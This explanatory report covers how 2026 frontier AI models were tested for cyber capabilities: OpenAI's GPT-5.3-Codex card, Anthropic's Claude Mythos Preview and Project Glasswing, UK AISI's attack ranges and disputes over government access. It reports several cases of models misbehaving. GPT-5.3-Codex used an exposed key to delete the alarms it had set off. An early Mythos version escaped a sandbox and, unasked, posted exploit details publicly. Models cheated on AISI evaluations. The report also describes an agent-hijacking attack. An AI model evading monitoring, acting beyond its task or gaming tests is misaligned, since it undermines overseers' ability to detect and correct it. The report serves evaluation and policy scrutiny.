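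Private tests can also have flaws. In the scenario about evading detection, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the alarms and deleted them. OpenAI had exposed the key by mistake, and once it fixed this, the model failed the scenario. In another case, the model read a password from badly protected log traffic instead of cracking the encryption, but it solved the task as intended after OpenAI fixed the flaw. A count of passes alone would not have shown the difference between these cases, so someone has to read what the model did.

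The people who judge the test results usually work for the developer. OpenAI writes the thresholds, chooses the tests, sets the pass marks and judges the results, and the text of the GPT-5.3-Codex card does not give the pass marks. OpenAI also interprets its own rules. In the same card, it wrote that its framework could suggest that any internal use of a High cyber model requires safeguards. It said it had meant this only for models that can also work independently for long periods, and admitted that it had no robust tests for that ability. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version of that framework, welcomes several of the changes but finds that the policy still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

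The developers' best reply is that they let outsiders test their models and publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI's card includes Irregular's mixed results and UK AISI's jailbreak. In November 2026 the company expanded outside access by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI systems and their risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

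Critics replied that Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September and delivered less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from what it publishes, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The initial assessments cover alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and the safeguards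 around models in training and internal use. OpenAI, not the four assessors, still decides whether a model is High or Critical in cyber, and the government bodies with test access are the outsiders best placed to question that decision.

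## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld from the public, briefed to government

The public learned of Claude Mythos Preview when a draft blog post about it leaked because someone at Anthropic had misconfigured the software that manages its website. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning of a coming wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic's staff had begun using an early version on 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had not done for any earlier model.

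On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. The system card attributes this decision largely to the model's cyber abilities, and adds in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. Cheng and colleagues later explained that Anthropic's testers were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn the complex flaws it found into the building blocks of an exploit and assemble those into a complete attack.

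### Project Glasswing

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead offered the model to organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits would pay for about 5,000 searches the size of the one over OpenBSD, whose thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

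The purpose was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to reach similar abilities before long, and it wanted the most important software repaired by then. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview, but hoped eventually to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

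Anthropic's classifiers monitored three kinds of request from Glasswing partners but did not block them: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, and ordinary dual uses such as looking for vulnerabilities. Blocking these requests would have stopped the partners from doing the work they had the model for. Protection against misuse therefore depended mainly on choosing the partners well and keeping everyone else out. Efforts to keep others out failed within about two weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), cites a Reuters report of 22 April that unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic said it had revoked their access and knew of no other such problem.

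The model's own behavior was another reason for caution. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic reports nothing so severe from the final version, but still urged partners not to use it where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to undo.

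### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model used the file-by-file search described earlier. Carlini and colleagues describe vulnerabilities that it found, almost all of them without human help after the opening instruction. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to look for a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a working exploit in the morning.

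The best-known find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code. It combines a missing check with an arithmetic overflow, and it lets an attacker repeatedly crash any machine that accepts ordinary network connections, but not take control of it. Another flaw had sat for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. A file can exploit this flaw to make FFmpeg write a few bytes where it should not, but Carlini and colleagues rate it below critical and doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack. These two flaws are good evidence that the model finds bugs that people and automated tools have missed, but weaker evidence that it finds bugs an attacker would want. The flaw in FreeBSD is stronger evidence of that, because the model's exploit for it gave full control to someone with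 no account on the machine.

Most of the thousands of flaws the model had found were still secret because nobody had fixed them. Anthropic gave two reasons to believe the total. Its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. Anthropic also published hashes for many of the findings. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document that doesn't reveal what the document says. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. This proves that Anthropic had written the document by the time it published the hash, but nobody can use the hash to check whether the flaw is real or serious until the document is released.

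The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, is easier to assess because both models did the same tasks.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Milder crashes in about 1,000 open-source projects | About 250–275 | 595 |
| Complete control of a program in the same projects | 0 | 10 |
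| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |

Mythos Preview was moderately better than Opus 4.6 at finding bugs, which Opus 4.6 already did well, and much better at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox flaws itself but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and got partway to control in another 29 cases.

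The system card describes a formal version of the Firefox trial. Testers gave the model 250 attempts, five at each of 50 groups of crashes, and asked it to copy a secret file, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. They ran only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that would normally contain an attack, so no success amounted to breaking into a complete browser. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, regardless of the crash it started from, so the 181 exploits are closer to repeated solutions of two problems than to solutions of 181 different ones. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably. Carlini and colleagues describe a separate exploit by Mythos Preview, for an unnamed browser, that linked four vulnerabilities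 and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

The model failed some tests. It found a flaw that lets a program inside a virtual machine (an isolated computer simulated in software) write to the host's memory, but it could not build a working exploit. An outside tester, whom the system card does not name, found that the model could not break out of a properly configured and updated sandbox by any new method.

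Anthropic says the skill behind these results emerged from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is hard for outsiders to check because the company has not published its training data. In the system card, it attributes the model's unusually large overall improvement to advances by its human researchers, but withholds the details as sensitive. The model could still have learned about security in training, since a model can pick up a good deal from public code and writing on the internet without any exercise aimed at hacking. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a developer could arrive at a similar model while trying only to make it better at programming.

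### Whom Anthropic told

Anthropic's launch text refers to "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), published the same day, a company official said those briefed included the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the civilian side of the US government and advises the operators of power plants, banks and other critical services. The official would not say whether Anthropic had also briefed the Pentagon, with which it had been in dispute for months. According to an official cited in Defense One (2026), the Commerce briefings went to CAISI, the testing centre.

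Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic official, the briefings came before any external release and covered the model's full capabilities. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks by 7 April, so if the official counted their access as an external release, the briefings had begun by March. That fits the timing in the Axios reporting that Nolan cites. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Briefed Trump Administration on Mythos Before Any Public Announcement*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also confirmed that the company had briefed the administration. Its headline is poor evidence of the timing, because the article wrongly treats the model as still unannounced.

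This account comes entirely from Anthropic. CISA and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Axios' questions about the briefings, and most of what is known about the government's side comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April that the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, was using the model. Two sources confirmed this, and one said its use was spreading within the Defense Department. The department was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

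Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA did not have the model, although CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had therefore been briefed on what Mythos Preview could do to the systems it protects, but could not run the model on them. CISA had access by June, when an official told Defense One (2026) that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had not set clear parameters for using the model. In July, *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that a CISA team was scanning federal code with it. Reuters had three sources, none of them official, and neither CISA nor Anthropic commented on the record.

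Meanwhile, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), the White House reportedly held calls with the heads of large technology and security companies about models like Mythos Preview, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leading its response. The White House also discussed wider government access to Mythos Preview with Anthropic, according to techyes' *Anthropic mythos preview cisa left out* (2026), which cites Axios. By May the White House was reportedly considering an executive order on vetting new models, which Just Security took as a sign that it might stop leaving safeguards to the companies.

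Anthropic therefore briefed the US government and, by its own account, gave unnamed government organisations test access before launch. None of these reports says that officials asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic presents limiting access as its own decision, and the reported talks were about expanding government access to the model.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

Glasswing's partners search their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) puts the partners' total at more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.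 The partners count and rate these flaws themselves, so the total has no outside check. Mozilla's increase may also partly reflect how hard its staff looked, as well as a better model.

More is public about the open-source work because Anthropic keeps a running count. Coopersmith (2026) copied the figures for reports and patches on 22 May to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them. The November column includes vulnerabilities found by other Claude models.

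| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from about 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Over those five months, Anthropic sent between six and seven reports for every patch issued. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

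In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. The first reason has since weakened, because the 90 days had run out by late August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, only 39% of the reports would have been patched. Anthropic's own checking is also slow. The six security firms it hired had confirmed 6,009 findings as real by November, but only 1,862 of these had gone on to maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings directly, without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

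Companies that own their code can patch it faster because they do not have to persuade volunteers to accept a report and write the repair. Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. On this evidence, most open-source projects were not held back by the lack of a better model for finding flaws.

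The findings also turned out less severe than Anthropic's first sample had suggested. By May reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved one of those two ratings. Maintainers rated flaws lower still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two classes and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, although they may have some reason to play down flaws in their own work.

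Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws at the time, while its ledger showed 202, and that the separate lists of public advisories did not match the main ledger either. Eighteen of the flaws whose details were public had been patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger also held 245 withdrawn entries, more than it marked as fixed, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. The withdrawals are weaker evidence than he suggests, because they made up 9% of the 2,736 entries, roughly the error rate Anthropic had admitted to, and they outnumbered the fixes mainly because there were so few fixes. The mismatched totals are more troubling, since outsiders depend on those records to check the programme.

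### Whether the model was exceptional

Carlini and colleagues call the model "a watershed moment for security". Some security specialists think this greatly overstates the case. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. It also objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details others need to check its figures. In April, the blog's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) had already said the launch came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes".

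Several people tried to reproduce the finds in Anthropic's showcase with cheaper models. AISLE's tests, mentioned earlier, are the best known. Some of the figures come from the blog *Everything an AI Knows* (2026), a weak source that appears to be machine-written. All eight models AISLE tried detected the FreeBSD flaw, and one with only 3.6 billion parameters, costing 11 cents per million tokens, recovered the core reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), a sceptical briefing for company boards, describes a run that produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75, two of which matched showcased flaws. It advises boards to pay no premium for Mythos's security skills until someone independent has verified them, and to ask vendors for confirmed, fixed flaws instead of counts produced by a model.

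These experiments show that a model need not be at the frontier to recognise such a flaw. They show less about whether it could find one unaided, because AISLE had pointed its models to the relevant code, and anyone repeating a published discovery knows there is something to find. A fair test would give both models the same large codebase, the same budget and no hints, and would count false alarms as well as real flaws. The match described in the briefing is also limited to discovery, while Cheng and colleagues had worried most about complete attacks. However, AISLE has found at least one real flaw before Anthropic. VulnCheck noted in June that AISLE had found a vulnerability in OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

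Outside testers provide better support for Anthropic's claims. Academic testing in ExploitBench verified the model's lead at building exploits, and UK AISI, which also tested it on simulated networks, found it more capable than any earlier model. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports AISI's conclusion that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. These results make Schneier's blanket denial hard to sustain for exploitation. His denial is more plausible for finding vulnerabilities, since the gap to other models is smaller there and nobody has publicly run a fair comparison.

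A separate objection is that Mythos Preview was a normal step in a period of already rapid progress. Anthropic tried to measure this, but the result was inconclusive. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index, using about 300 models to work out how hard each benchmark is. It then divided the index's recent rate of improvement by its earlier rate, so a ratio of 1 would mean no change of pace. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model marked the start of the recent period. Both figures point to acceleration, but the range is wide, the trend is based on only a few models, and hardly any of the benchmarks were difficult enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. The index also measures general ability, not only hacking. UK AISI, as quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, called the model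 a step up in a field where cyber performance was already advancing rapidly.

Steady progress can also produce a sudden change in what a model completes. An exploit takes many steps, and a mistake in any one of them can ruin it. If there are *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole exploit succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. In a hypothetical exploit of 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 54%. An improvement of this size on single steps can therefore turn a useless tool into a dangerous one. The jump from 2 Firefox exploits to 181, alongside a rise from 67% to 83% on CyberGym, is what one would expect if something like this had happened. Attackers need finished exploits, so the jump matters more for the question of release than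 the steady progress behind it.

Sceptics also point to Anthropic's commercial interest. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that news of the programme's expansion arrived alongside a confidential filing for a stock market listing and a funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. It calls Glasswing the company's "most concrete enterprise moat". Describing a model as too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities, and free credits accustom large companies to a product they will later pay for. But Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model while the restriction lasted. Its commercial interest is a good reason to discount claims that only Anthropic can check, such as the early severity ratings, but not reports of flaws that maintainers have confirmed and patched.

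The rise in vulnerability disclosures extends well beyond Glasswing. Epoch AI tracked disclosures from 21 notable organisations, chosen to exclude low-quality reports, and found a spike. It thinks part of the rise is almost certainly due to flaws becoming easier to find, but cautions that there may be other causes. The figures cannot separate Mythos Preview's contribution from that of other models, and companies have a reason to search harder with whatever tools they own if they expect attackers to have such models soon.

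### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic wrote on 22 May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that none, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to release one. By then, UK AISI was comparing a newer version of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it found Anthropic's model ahead. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview. The export controls interrupted the release, and Fable 5 became available again in early July. Defenders therefore had two to three months before a comparable model became more widely available.

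That was long enough for large companies with their own security staff to find and fix many flaws. Open-source maintainers benefited much less. By 22 May they had patched fewer than 100 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and most of its findings had not reached them. Glasswing meanwhile added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The new members increased the amount of scanning, but they could not write patches for volunteer maintainers unless they lent staff as well as computing time.

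On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply to the three-tier program to use models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of their requests blocked.

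## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

Much of the outside evidence about Mythos Preview comes from UK AISI, which the British government set up in 2023. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its staff began by asking chatbots questions about hacking, moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, and now also have models attack simulated company networks.

### What a government tester adds

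AISI gives the same tasks to models from competing companies, so it can say which is ahead. Developers mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones, and they have products to sell. AISI can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre draws on the results in its advice to businesses.

Government testers also have skills that a developer may lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits them with expertise in national security and measurement, and describes a case where it helped. CAISI's specialists found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions,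 and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated its user on other websites.

AISI gets models through voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign agreements with both the British and American institutes, and AISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. The British and American governments agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Developers give AISI their models before release, often with some safety filters switched off. A developer can stop sending models at any time, and AISI has no power to block a release.

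### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The model has to map the network, break into machines, steal passwords and use them to reach other machines, and reverse-engineer compiled programs. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

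The model works through a simple agent program that lets it alternate between reasoning and running commands. It has Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and extra cyber software. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and one cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes and how often it finishes the whole attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI reported on open-weight models and, with CAISI, on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

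| Model | Reported | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

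AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones. The newer checkpoint was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, according to CAISI (2026). Kimi K3 also finished it once, about three months after AISI reported the first success. Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's parameters within days. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But it was much weaker at building exploits. It failed to run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

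The gap between open-weight and closed models suggests how long a restricted release can keep an ability scarce. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on short tasks but only a nearly seven-month-old one on the range The Last Ones, and AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few ranges. Price is also a concern, since an attempt on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised rates, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

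### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are a small sample. Suppose a model finishes each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten is then

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. An exact 95% interval contains every value of *p* that the result does not make implausible. For 3 successes in 10, it starts at about 7%, because a model with a lower *p* would reach three or more successes less than 2.5% of the time. It ends at about 65%, because a model with a higher *p* would get three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

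| Complete attacks | Plausible range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap widely, so these results do not firmly establish a difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, or between the newer version and GPT-5.5. If two equally good models succeed nine times in twenty attempts between them, chance alone will split the successes at least as unevenly as 6 and 3 about 37% of the time.

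Even the first completions in April are limited evidence of an improvement over Opus 4.6, because that model's zero completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The average number of steps completed gives more information, because an attempt that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 5. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview's much better results at building exploits also suggest that it was more capable. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower likewise makes it more likely that this checkpoint was better than the first. By contrast, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Kimi K3's single success and the best model's seven only about 2% of the time.

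AISI would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time. At the price of Opus 4.6, those attempts would cost around $3,600 per model, so cost is probably not the main obstacle. The main obstacle may be time, since outside testers often have a model only briefly. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

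A release decision may not require knowing the exact success rate, since even a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

### What the range leaves out

The simulated network has no security staff watching for intruders, no software that detects suspicious behaviour, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. CAISI notes that the simulated network was deliberately built with a route to the goal, whereas a real network may have none. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them. AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

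Other features of the test make models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with a higher limit. An attacker could also improve on AISI's simple agent program. When a model gets stuck, readers cannot tell from the number of completed steps whether it lacked a hacking technique or lost track of a long plan. Cheating can raise scores, and AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

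The obvious remedy is to add defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that relevant tests will probably need people who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. That makes models harder to compare, because one might score higher only by facing weaker defenders. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents, and warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. The July average of 28.5 steps out of 32 suggests that they are already close to that point. As of late October, AISI's blog had listed no results from a defended range.

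### The cyber time horizon

Since AISI has only a few ranges, it measures the pace of progress with a larger set of short, self-contained tasks, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a compiled program does. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It then estimates the length of task at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, and calls this the model's cyber time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. This is the expert's time, not the model's, and the model could not necessarily do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes. AISI notes that models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

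If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it will be

*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

AISI's estimate of *d*, the horizon's doubling time, has fallen quickly. In November 2025 it was eight months, a figure the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published that December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 it was 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, a horizon that doubles every eight months reaches about 45 minutes after a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months reaches about 94. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said in May that it did not know whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

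The estimate for these two models is especially uncertain because the tasks were too easy for them. They almost never failed, so the results can show that their horizons are long but not how long. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed its token limit.

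AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the budget for the range. This limit keeps results comparable with those of older models, and without it success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. However, the results understate what newer models can do. The doubling time therefore describes progress under a fixed, rather tight budget that an attacker would have no reason to observe.

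The human times are also rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has few measured times for the six longest tasks, and if those take an expert half as long as AISI thinks, the longest horizons are too high. The trend is also based on few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

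The best support for the trend comes from METR, which measures the same kind of time horizon for software engineering. AISI calculated from METR's data that this horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. Similar rates from two separate sets of tasks make it less likely that the cyber result comes from an odd choice of tasks. They also fit the close connection between programming and hacking. Neither set shows how soon models will be able to beat an alert defender.

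### The dispute over who tests first

AISI can only test models it has access to. Politico reported that in September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The request applied to another government's access for testing rather than to public use. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which relays Politico's report in Greek, the companies had to choose between turning away one of the best-resourced government testers in the world and displeasing the White House.

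The official said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", but AISI had tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before their release. If the policy already existed, either it allowed British tests after American ones or the White House did not always insist on it.

Reports that companies withheld models went further than the confirmed facts. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September. Neither company had replied to his questions when he published. The only confirmed gap in access is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to US organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap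 in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September, before Politico's report, but said AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

| Model | What is known about AISI's access |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested before launch, then again in a newer version |
| GPT-5.5 | Tested, with range results published in May |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tested, including in July runs on the live internet in which agents acted against real organisations |
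| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before its release on 3 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access at release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld, but neither company confirmed it |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under evaluation by 12 October |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarised AISI's findings on Astra on 3 September, so AISI must have had the model by then. AISI published the findings itself on 28 September, days after Politico's report, but the later date does not show that access continued despite the request. The findings concern whether, in simulations, Astra would attack targets outside its assignment. AISI's blog lists no result for the model on The Last Ones.

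On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this followed work with developers and the US government. In a speech that day, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan described weeks of talks in Scotland and New York "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He chose the word "retain" carefully, because ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

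Narayan named only Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so his statement does not establish whether AISI had received the September models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also does not show that Washington had given up being the first to test models. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reports that Google gave the US government early access to Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, so American agencies may well have seen it before AISI did.

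The American position has a reasonable basis. A model that finds flaws in widely used software also endangers government networks, and each additional organisation with early access is another place it could leak from. But a second team often finds what the first one missed, as AISI did with its jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the British tests begin only after a long American review, a company in a hurry may release the model before the tests are finished.

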